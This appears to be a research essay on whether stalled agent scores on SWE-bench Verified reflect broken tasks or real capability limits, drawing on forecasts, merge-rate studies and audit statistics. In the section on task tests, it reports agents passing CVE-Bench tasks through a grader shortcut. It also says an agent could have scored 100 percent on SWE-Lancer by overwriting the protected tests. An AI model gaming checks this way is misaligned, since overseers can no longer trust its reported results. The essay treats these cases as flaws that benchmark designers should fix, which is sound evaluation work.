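In *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, posted in July 2025, the LessWrong user wingspan (2025) checked the AI 2027 scenario's only two numerical predictions for mid-2025. The best SWE-bench Verified score had risen from about 65 to 75 percent, against a forecast of 85, and the best OSWorld score had risen from 38 to 45 percent, against a forecast of 65. If everything took twice as long as predicted, wingspan reasoned, self-improving AI would arrive in 2029 instead of 2027.

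wingspan was careful about how much this showed. The post warns that one delayed product launch could change the picture, that GPT-5 was about to come out, and that slow progress on SWE-bench isn't necessarily slow progress in agents. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, replied that he mostly agreed and that the results should nudge people towards slightly longer timelines. But he thought wingspan was reading too much into a few early results. He also explained that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August.

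The size of the miss depends heavily on the starting score. wingspan started from 65 percent, the top of the public leaderboard, while the authors later used 72 percent. Starting from 65 percent, the gain by the end of August was 9.5 of the predicted 20 points, or 48 percent of the forecast gain, compared with 19 percent when starting from 72. Aaron Staley, the commenter who also predicted the stall on OSWorld, pointed out this ambiguity at the time. Scores also depended on the number of attempts allowed. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7 percent with one attempt per task and 80.2 percent with extra computing power for parallel attempts.

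Staley also calculated that successive Claude Sonnet models had gained about 3.5 points a month. At that rate, scores would have reached 83 or 84 percent at the end of August, but they would also have passed 100 percent early in 2026. Extending the same scores in log-odds, which allows for smaller gains near 100 percent, gives about 81 percent for August and 89 percent for the end of the year. The survey's median of 88 percent was therefore a reasonable extrapolation, and scores did fall behind their earlier trend.

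The replies discussed contamination and OSWorld's grading, but nobody suggested that broken tasks might be holding down scores on SWE-bench Verified. Staley took the small differences between the top models as a sign that the remaining tasks were "quite difficult", though there were other possible explanations.

The OSWorld record passed 65 percent by October, about a month or two later than forecast, though with an agent that made ten attempts at each task. The SWE-bench Verified record didn't pass 85 percent until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent. That was a year after the scenario came out, instead of the predicted five months. wingspan had guessed that these milestones would take twice as long as predicted, which was too pessimistic for OSWorld and slightly too optimistic for SWE-bench Verified.

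Others disagreed about what the same evidence meant. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025, called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and estimated that reality was about one month behind them. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded instead that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough, partly because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood later nearly doubled its probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from around 15 percent to a little under 30. People who lengthened their timelines because of 2025 scores often shortened them again within a year.

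### The curves that levelled off below 80 percent

A LessWrong commenter tried to estimate the share of impossible tasks by fitting S-shaped curves to the scores on four rankings. The point where each curve levelled off was fitted to the data. If some tasks were impossible, this point should be the highest achievable score. All four curves levelled off below 80 percent.

Taken literally, that meant more than 20 percent of the tasks were impossible. The commenter thought this was "clearly way too high" and concluded that progress was more likely to be slowing, which would also make the curves level off too early. A reply cited Brand and Denain's range of 5 to 10 percent.

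This was a sensible judgment given the estimates at the time, but the premise looks weaker now. Later reviews of SWE-bench Verified faulted as many as 23 percent of its tasks, so an error rate near 20 percent was not absurd, even though most of those tasks turned out to be passable. Models have since scored above 95 percent, so the fitted limit was wrong whether broken tasks or slowing progress caused the early flattening. Either could have produced it, so the commenter could not have identified the cause from the curves.

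### Correcting the forecasts for broken tasks

If agents could never pass the tasks that OpenAI's engineers judged broken, the highest possible score was 83.6 percent. Opus 4.1's 74.5 percent would be 89 percent of that maximum, and Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9 percent at the end of the year would be 97 percent of it. The forecasts of 85 and 88 percent would have been impossible to reach, however much agents improved.

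That makes the forecasts look better than they were, because the starting score needs the same correction. A score of 72 percent was already 86 percent of the achievable maximum. A fairer comparison is how much of the remaining gap the models closed. With a starting score S₀, a later score S₁ and a ceiling C, that share is:

(S₁ − S₀) / (C − S₀)

*AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent. Someone who thought every task was passable would read that as closing 13 of the 28 missing points, or 46 percent of the gap. The survey's median amounts to closing 58 percent of it, counting from 71.7 percent. The table compares these predictions with the result under different ceilings:

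| Forecast | Predicted share of the gap closed | Actual share, ceiling 100% | Actual share, ceiling 90% | Actual share, ceiling 83.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, August 2025 | 46% | 9% | 14% | 22% |
| Survey, December 2025 | 58% | 33% | 50% | 77% |

A score ceiling can't plausibly explain the *AI 2027* forecast's miss, because the ceiling would have to be about 77 percent, and a model passed that within months. But a ceiling below about 88 percent would fully account for the survey's miss. With OpenAI's figure for the ceiling, the models closed more of the gap than the forecasters expected.

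Claude Mythos 5 later reached 95.5 percent, which limits this correction. If that score is the ceiling, the 2025 models closed only 39 percent of the gap, and the survey's forecast is again too high. But that ceiling probably makes the forecast look worse than it was, because a task that a 2026 model passes by remembering a function name, or by inferring it from the rest of the code, may have been practically impossible for a 2025 model.

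The regraded patches give a more direct estimate. With looser tests, the Opus 4.5 agent scored 87.4 percent, almost exactly the survey's median. But that figure is probably somewhat too high, and looser tests would also have raised the starting score. So strict tests probably explain some of the survey's seven-point miss, and possibly most of it.

The misses can also be measured in time, which requires no estimate of the ceiling. Mythos Preview passed both forecast scores in April 2026, about seven months after the date forecast in *AI 2027* and three months after the survey's. Memorisation may have raised its score, but the score would have to fall by almost six points to drop below 88.

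### Measures with more room

A general slowdown should also show up on tests that current models are far from completing. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 90 minutes and Claude Opus 4 about 80, according to *tdko's Shortform*. By April 2026, the longest was about 17 hours, according to Globaia, roughly 11 times o3's. The exact multiple is uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable and changed its task set in between.

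Time horizons also kept growing during the SWE-bench stall. METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025, as an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5. Even the review that put overall progress at 65 percent found the time horizon for 80 percent reliability growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central *AI 2027* forecast. The pace was 0.66 times that of the forecast's originally published curve, which was steeper and contained an error.

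SWE-bench Verified could show little of this growth because most of its tasks should take a programmer less than an hour. Once a model can usually handle tasks of that length, it gains few points from learning to do day-long tasks. It may still fail some short tasks because of unfair tests or careless mistakes.

Time horizons are imprecise too. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves that match the past data equally well but give very different forecasts. The measurements are good evidence that progress continued over the year, but they are too imprecise to rule out a slowdown of a few months.

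Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on it grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In the analysis behind this finding, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI rescaled one benchmark, WeirdML V2, to account for its ceiling and for lucky guesses:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate)

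With no guessing, this is the same as dividing the score by the ceiling. It works well when the ceiling is known, but the ceiling for SWE-bench Verified isn't known.

The Remote Labor Index has shown one of the largest gains. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often people judge their work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent shows that the SWE-bench stall wasn't the start of a lasting plateau in agents' abilities. It doesn't show how fast agents improved during the stall, because most of those 13 months came after it.

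The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also beat expectations, reaching $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 against the survey's median forecast of $16 billion. Revenue depends on sales and prices as well as the models' ability, but unlike a benchmark score, it isn't measured against an answer key that may contain errors.

### Patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

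Blaming broken tasks for a low score can also hide a real weakness. A developer who assumes the 20 percent of tasks an agent still fails are unfair has little reason to look at those failures. Even when an agent passes a task, its work may be unfinished.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had already reported that, on 18 real programming tasks, agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low quality. In a larger study that METR published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and decided whether they would merge each one.

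The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes without knowing who had written each patch. They accepted only 68 percent, although the projects had merged all 47. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34 percent has an adjusted rate of 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than test scores.

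Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and others had only stylistic problems. METR doesn't attribute the rejections to a capability limit, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might fix many of the problems. But an agent close to the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified can still be far from producing code that maintainers want.

The study also gives some evidence against the broken-task explanation. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue, though with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 19 percent. Regrading, by contrast, suggested that strict tests caused 39 percent of a leading agent's failures. The two results are hard to compare because METR's sample included weaker models, which fail more often through their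 own mistakes, and because maintainers might reject a patch that fixes the bug but is badly written. Still, the review is a reason not to assume that most failed patches are correct.

### The debate over merge rates

METR also found that merge rates had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. It called this weak evidence because the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

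Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post from the same month, went further, arguing that merge rates had not improved since early 2025 and that language models had therefore "not improved in their programming abilities for over a year". The author compared three descriptions of METR's five data points: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a flat line. To test each description, the author left out one model at a time, fitted the description to the other four, and measured how well it predicted the missing one. The flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line.

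Five points are too few for this conclusion. A flat line has only one number to estimate, so it often predicts better than a sloping one even when there is a real trend. METR tested each model on 95 tasks, and the average raw merge rate was about 21 percent. Chance alone then gives each adjusted merge rate a typical error of:

√(0.21 × 0.79 / 95) / 0.68 ≈ 0.06

That error is 6 percentage points. Given the release dates of these five models, a sloping line would on average beat a flat one only if the true merge rate had risen by about 2.4 times that error, or 15 points, over the whole period. A real gain of 10 points would usually have looked like no gain.

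The choice of models also matters. One reply to *Are LLMs not getting better?* on LessWrong pointed out that the five models tested were a mix of flagship and mid-sized ones, which can hide a trend. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study left out Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which many programmers considered a clear step up. Another commenter partly agreed with the post and thought that scaffolds had improved more steadily than models.

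METR's breakdown of the rejections also shows progress that the merge rate doesn't measure. The merge rate barely moved between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, but many patches went from failing the tests to being rejected only for code quality. Both kinds of patch count as zero, even though the second kind needs much less work to fix.

The post acknowledged that newer models might be better and that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully. There was already some evidence of improvement in METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), where newer models sped up experienced developers, whereas models from early 2025 had slowed them down. METR no longer trusts this kind of trial, because some developers declined to take part or kept certain work out of the study. It thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than the data show.

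Results from real projects since then are mixed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at 1,105 attempts by agents to make software faster. The monthly acceptance rate has stayed between 53 and 69 percent since May 2025, without the steep rise seen in benchmark scores. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merge rates rose for some kinds of work, such as implementing functions and user interfaces, and fell for others.

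Neither study holds the difficulty of the work constant. If people give better agents harder jobs, the acceptance rate can stay flat while the agents improve. The acceptance rate also depends on who submits the change. In the first study, project owners got 77 percent of their agents' fixes accepted, compared with 6 percent for people with no connection to the project.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source maintainers write grading criteria for its FrontierCode benchmark (*Introducing FrontierCode*, June 2026). A patch that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and other patches get a weighted score. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra 53.3 percent, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, they scored 45.5 and 42.8 percent.

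Cognition sells a product for this kind of work, and rubrics, like tests, can be wrong. But these scores suggest that even models far better than those in METR's study still often fall short of what maintainers want. They can't be used to tell whether merge rates stalled in 2025, because Cognition's published comparison leaves out that year's models. Running those older models on the same version would test the claim much better than fitting lines to five points.

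## Tests that tell broken tasks from missing ability

Finding out why agent scores have stalled requires looking at the individual tasks that agents fail, because overall scores can't separate broken tasks from missing ability, even when tracked over a long period. Six tests can help, though each can mislead on its own. Some of the best evidence comes from fixing a suspected fault in a task and rerunning the same agents.

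### Why the score curve can't decide

Test theory, the statistics of exams, has a standard formula for questions that even very able people sometimes get wrong. The four-parameter logistic model gives the probability that someone of ability θ answers a question correctly:

P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the probability rises with ability. The lower limit c is the chance of a lucky guess. The upper limit d is the chance that someone of unlimited ability succeeds. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) explains that d falls below 1 in exams because capable people slip or stop paying attention.

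For a whole benchmark, d can stand for the ceiling that broken tasks set. Suppose time stands in for ability and nobody passes by guessing (c = 0). Here are two invented benchmarks, with t in quarters of a year:

- Ceiling of 85 percent: S = 0.85 / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − 5)))
- Ceiling of 100 percent and 8 percent slower growth: S = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.461(t − 5.68)))

| Quarter | Score with a ceiling of 85% | Score with a ceiling of 100% |
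|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| 5 | 42.5% | 42.2% |
| 6 | 52.9% | 53.7% |
| 7 | 62.1% | 64.8% |
| 9 | 74.9% | 82.2% |
| 11 | 81.0% | 92.1% |

For the first six quarters, the scores are never more than a point apart. The same agent's score can vary by more than that between runs, so nobody could tell from those quarters which ceiling was right.

Later scores distinguish these two curves but still don't show why scores stall. Suppose the scores follow the first curve and reach 81 percent. Ability could have grown at a steady pace under an 85 percent ceiling. It's also possible that every task is passable and progress slowed, since the log-odds of the score rose by 0.49 in the first quarter shown and by only 0.15 in the last. Both explanations fit every score exactly because the score is the only measure of ability here.

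### How likely an unsolved task is to be broken

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which 10 percent are broken. Of the broken tasks, 90 percent defeat every model, and so do 10 percent of the sound ones. That makes 90 unsolved tasks that are broken (90 percent of 100) and 90 that are sound (10 percent of 900). A task that defeats every model is therefore broken with a probability of one half:

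0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

A broken task is nine times as likely to go unsolved, but there are nine times as many sound tasks.

The probability that an unsolved task is broken depends on how hard the sound tasks are. It is 91 percent if only 1 percent of the sound tasks are too hard for every model, but 14 percent if 60 percent are. Anthropic's rule of thumb that zero passes in 100 tries usually means a broken task is therefore more reliable on the 20 to 50 simple tasks it advises developers to start with than on a hard benchmark like Terminal-Bench 3. The rule could also mislead on *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), where models must find inputs that crash real software with confirmed vulnerabilities. No model found such an input for 13 of the 77 challenges.

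Aggarwal and Hu's two AI judges flagged 89 percent of broken tasks and 4 percent of sound ones. If a task had a 50 percent chance of being broken before an audit with those error rates, a flag would raise that chance to 96 percent (0.89 / (0.89 + 0.04)), and a clean verdict would lower it to 10 percent (0.11 / (0.11 + 0.96)).

However, the 4 percent comes from tasks that nearly all the leading agents solve. A reviewer may fault sound tasks much more often when no agent solves them. If the reviewer faulted 40 percent of those tasks, a flag would raise the probability that a task is broken from 50 percent to only 69 percent. If the reviewer faulted them as often as broken tasks, a flag would leave the probability at 50 percent.

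A second opinion helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. In Aggarwal and Hu's main test, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 18 percent of the sound tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4 percent. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on a false flag for less than 1 percent of the sound tasks. They agreed on 4 percent, so requiring GPT-6.1 Sol to agree removed none of Claude's false flags.

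### The six tests

| Test | If the tasks are broken | If the models have reached a capability limit | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution | It may fail | It passes | The grader may accept only that solution |
| Have a skilled person solve the task from the visible instructions | The person lacks needed information, or does the work and still fails | The person passes | The person may lack the skill, or happen to know an unstated convention |
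| Audit failed tasks alongside passed ones | Reviewers fault many more of the failed tasks | Reviewers fault both at similar rates | Hard tasks may have more faults, or merely look faulty |
| Pool many attempts and models | Some tasks stay at zero for weak and strong models alike | Tasks also stay at zero, until stronger models pass them | Similar models fail together, and a lucky pass can hide a fault |
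| Change the scaffold and budget | Scores barely move | Scores barely move | The new scaffold may suit one model or exploit the grader |
| Write fresh tasks of the same kind | Agents do better on the new tasks | Agents fail about as often | The new tasks may be easier, or have faults of their own |

Running the reference solution takes little effort, and it catches crashed environments and dead links. It is a weak test for overly strict graders, since every SWE-bench task passed it when the benchmark's creators built the benchmark. A better test is to run a second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first.

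Examining suspiciously easy passes also helps. Zhu and colleagues did this on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. In trial runs, agents kept passing one kind of task, which required them to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. But the agents could also contact the server themselves. When Zhu and colleagues closed this shortcut, success rates fell by 10 percent.

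Having a person attempt the task is the most direct way to find missing instructions. Anthropic recommends tasks that two experts could pass themselves and would independently grade the same way. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to write a script, but the instructions didn't specify where to save it, and the tests checked one particular location. Anthropic also describes tasks from METR's time-horizon benchmark that instructed agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

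Details missing from task descriptions can cause most of a grader's errors. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers reviewed 30 randomly chosen coding tasks and 58 verdicts by an AI grader. They judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts were fails, on tasks whose descriptions left out details of the original fix, such as the values a setting could take.

A reviewer who finds a detail missing from a task's instructions can add it and run the agents again. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the coding benchmark, reports a task that no agent had solved in the original version. All five tested systems solved it after the instructions stated a missing fallback rule. A result like this is convincing because nobody has to judge whether the old wording was fair. But the added sentence must not give away how to solve the problem, and ideally the same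 agents should attempt both versions.

An audit of failures needs a comparison group, which OpenAI's two audits lacked. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) shows one way to include one. For each benchmark, an expert solved a random 10 percent of the problems, plus a sample of those that at least one of two strong models had failed. The random sample gives an estimate of how common benchmark errors are overall. The sample of failures turns up errors faster, because a strong model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

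Pooling attempts reduces the effect of bad luck, but a handful is too few to rule it out. If a model fails all five attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent (the 95 percent upper confidence bound). After 100 straight failures, the bound is 3 percent. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models attempted about 100 new coding tasks five times each, with partial credit. Of the 699 model-task pairs, only 14 scored zero on every run and only 26 earned full credit on every run. Most of the lost points therefore came from partial or unreliable work, which an impossible task would not produce.

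Pooling results from several models doesn't help much in telling a broken task from missing ability when the models all fail for the same reason. On the hardest ExpertCrowd-SWE task, which involves exporting code to a hardware design language, all seven models scored between 2.3 and 2.7 percent. Something is stopping them all at about the same point, either a fault in the task or a step that none of them can do. *Benchmark Factory* notes that comparing models can't catch problems that lower every model's pass rate alike.

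Changing the scaffold or budget tests whether the setup was holding the agents back. It doesn't separate broken tasks from a capability limit, because scores should stay low in both cases. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed from 168 to 317 of the 500 tasks across nine scaffolds. Different teams built the scaffolds, so effort and budget varied too. Still, the tasks it passed in only some scaffolds were possible to pass, and most were within the model's ability.

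An agent that runs out of time can still pass the task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 78 of Gemini's runs hit the 50-minute limit, but 65 of them passed with the patch they had written by then, so the time limit can explain at most 13 of Gemini's failures.

Results on new tasks are the hardest to interpret because they depend on both the benchmark and the agents. The leading models solve about 99 percent of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which suggests that the original benchmark's faults were hiding a lot of ability. But V2 has 642 tasks, compared with 731 in the original's public part, and the score may overstate the models' ability if some of the missing tasks were valid but hard. On the newly written ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, the two leading models both earned full marks on only four tasks, and both scored below 60 percent on 20. These tasks involve unfamiliar codebases and are probably harder, so the low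 scores may reflect real limits without explaining the stall on older benchmarks. They could explain it only if the new tasks matched the old ones in difficulty.

New tasks also have faults. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of coding tasks in less common programming languages, started with 237 tasks whose instructions and tests its creators had already repaired. After studying 5,688 attempts by eight model configurations, the creators excluded 35 of them.

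Selecting for hard tasks can raise the share of broken ones. Like many benchmarks, *Longtail-SWE* mostly left out tasks that a smaller model solved every time. This filter removes sound tasks but keeps impossible ones. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate tasks are broken and the smaller model reliably solves 60 percent of the other 90. The filter leaves 36 sound tasks and all 10 broken ones, so the broken share rises from 10 percent to about 22 percent.

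### What task-by-task results add

SWE-bench's maintainers publish each agent's result on every task. The AIMS lab at Stanford University has collected these results for 134 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a total of 67,000 passes and failures. The lab fitted the Rasch model, a simpler version of the four-parameter model in which the probability of a pass depends only on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. On results left out of the fit, the model gave a higher probability of passing to a pass than to a failure 94 percent of the time. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports that models of this family also predict results on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

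This accuracy isn't evidence that every task is passable. The Rasch model has no upper limit, so it treats an impossible task as an extremely difficult one and predicts that these agents will fail either kind.

The results themselves are more informative. Liu and colleagues counted the tasks that nobody solved in progressively larger groups of agents:

| Agents compared | Tasks that none of them solved |
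|---|---|
| Top 2 | 86 |
| Top 5 | 60 |
| Top 10 | 51 |
| Top 20 | 41 |
| Top 50 | 35 |

At least 16 of the 51 tasks that none of the top ten agents solved were therefore solved by an agent ranked between 11th and 50th. Some of those passes may have been lucky, but they show that it is possible to pass the grader. Another 32 tasks had the same result for all 134 agents. The weakest agent passed only two tasks, so at least 30 of the 32 had never been solved. These unsolved tasks are the obvious ones to audit first.

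Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85 percent of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents had solved. The judges make mistakes, so this isn't the share with overly strict tests, but one can correct for the error rates. If x is the true share, then:

0.89x + 0.04(1 − x) = 0.85

This gives x = 0.95, where x is the share of unsolved tasks whose tests would reject some correct fix. If the judges caught every such test but also wrongly faulted 40 percent of the sound hard tasks, x would be 0.75. Most of the unsolved tasks therefore probably had overly strict tests, though later models have passed many of those tasks.

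In the published results, 90 percent of the failed patches on flagged tasks failed only the tests of the fix itself, compared with 51 percent on tasks that neither judge flagged. This fits the idea that the tests of flagged tasks are often at fault, since a patch that also breaks working features is more likely to be a bad patch.

Statistical methods can search such data for suspicious tasks automatically. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) fitted the four-parameter model to each of 19,164 multiple-choice questions, using answers from 114 models. A low upper limit can mean that the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the question is too hard for the best models. The fitted limits were also unstable, and one question with a wrong key got a limit of 0.73.

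Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, with the limit fixed at 1 and then at 0. If the key is wrong, stronger models tend to match it less often, so the second fit is better. GPT-5.4 labeled the key wrong for 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use a related sign. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that answer a question correctly should also tend to have higher total scores. Experts confirmed flaws in up to 84 percent of the questions flagged for breaking this pattern. But a sound question can also break it if it needs a different skill from the rest.

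These methods are weakest on the tasks that matter most for a plateau. If a task's grader is impossible to satisfy, every agent fails, so the task's scores can't correlate with anything. Land and Bikel remove questions that every model answers the same way before fitting, and separately examine those that every model got wrong. The methods are better at finding tasks that weak agents pass and strong ones fail, such as those where METR's grader penalised following the instructions. The methods also need many different models. When Land and Bikel cut their panel from 114 models to 7, the share of real errors among the 100 most suspicious questions fell from 98 to 71 percent. Land and Bikel treat a flag only as a reason to review a question.

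### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues developed their Agentic Benchmark Checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. Its first part, on the task and its environment, says developers should state which versions of the tools they use, start every run from a clean environment, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and run an automatic reference solution. They should also look for odd results in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

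The second part covers the grader, with different items for different kinds of agent output. A grader that compares text should accept different wordings of the same answer, and one that checks the state of a computer should accept every state a successful agent could produce. Under the third part, developers should report known flaws, estimate their effect and give the statistical uncertainty of the scores.

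Zhu and colleagues found flawed outcome checks in seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed, and reporting shortfalls in all ten. Of the six problems whose effects they list in their main findings, five raised scores and one, outdated website checks on OSWorld, lowered them. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could overwrite the password-protected test archive without the password. An agent could have scored 100 percent by replacing every test with one that always passes. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test data but never their arrangement, and so overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. The checklist is a good way to find faults, but someone still has to work out how much each one raises or lowers the score.

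### When the reviewers can't solve the tasks

The main objection to these tests is that reviewers may call a task broken because they can't solve it themselves. This risk grows as models overtake the people who examine them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stage at which people can no longer write questions that challenge the best models, check the answers, or tell a hard question from an ambiguous one. An audit at that stage might fault sound tasks as often as broken ones, and so be useless for telling them apart.

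Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that replacing tasks that no longer distinguish between models will cost more and more. As models improve, only the hardest tasks still distinguish between them, and few experts can write or check those tasks. Even the correct answer may be in dispute. In their formal model, though, the cost rises steeply because they assume that harder tasks are disproportionately expensive to produce.

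Experts are already scarce. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), specialists checked six physics benchmarks and found that wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and grading errors made models look substantially weaker than they were. The reviewers could check only 56 of the 70 research problems in CritPt because they couldn't find enough people in the right subfields.

Marro and colleagues respond by asking reviewers to do less. A reviewer who can't check a 50-page proof can often still easily check whether one step follows from the last. A reviewer who calls a task broken should likewise have to point to something others can check, such as two incompatible readings of the instructions or a correct solution that the grader rejects, and not just say they couldn't solve it.

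In one mathematics study, eight models wrote 352 questions, answered one another's, and tried to find specific errors in the answers and faults in the questions. Other models judged each claim, and people with postgraduate degrees decided the cases on which the judges disagreed. When weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced the people, the ranking of the eight models barely changed (the correlations were between 0.98 and 1). The models found it much easier to recognise errors than to avoid them. Their share of correct answers ranged from 16 to 99 percent depending on the model, but when they criticised answers, a stronger model agreed with them 88 to 96 percent of the time.

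This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only mathematics, where errors are unusually easy to isolate. It also couldn't include models beyond human understanding, so it used GPT-3.5 judging stronger models as a stand-in for people judging superhuman ones. That comparison may not hold.

Repairing a task and running the agents on it again is a stronger test than one that requires the reviewer to solve the task, because the reviewer only has to notice that the instructions leave something out. If the agents still fail after the repair, the missing detail wasn't the main obstacle.

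Auditors could also measure the bias directly by mixing in difficult tasks that an expert or a newer model has already solved under a fair grader, without telling the reviewers which ones. The share of those tasks that reviewers call broken is the false-flag rate required for the probability example. Aggarwal and Hu had no such tasks, so their judges' accuracy on hard, sound tasks is unknown.

AI reviewers can help where human experts are scarce, but they may share the blind spots of the agents they check. When Aggarwal and Hu withheld the judges' findings from Claude Opus 5.5 and allowed it to leave tests unchanged, it changed the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks and none of the 79 unflagged ones. As they point out, the model was also one of the judges, so it was partly repeating its own verdict. The regraded patches are better evidence because those results came from running code.

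Finding no fault in a task doesn't show that the task is sound. For some tasks, auditors will find no working solution, no agent that has succeeded and no fault, and they should count these separately. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks. Of the 20 it fails, auditors confirm that 8 reject correct work, see another agent properly solve 5, and can't classify the other 7. The highest possible score is then between 85 and 92 percent, and the agent passes between 87 and 94 percent of the tasks that can be passed.
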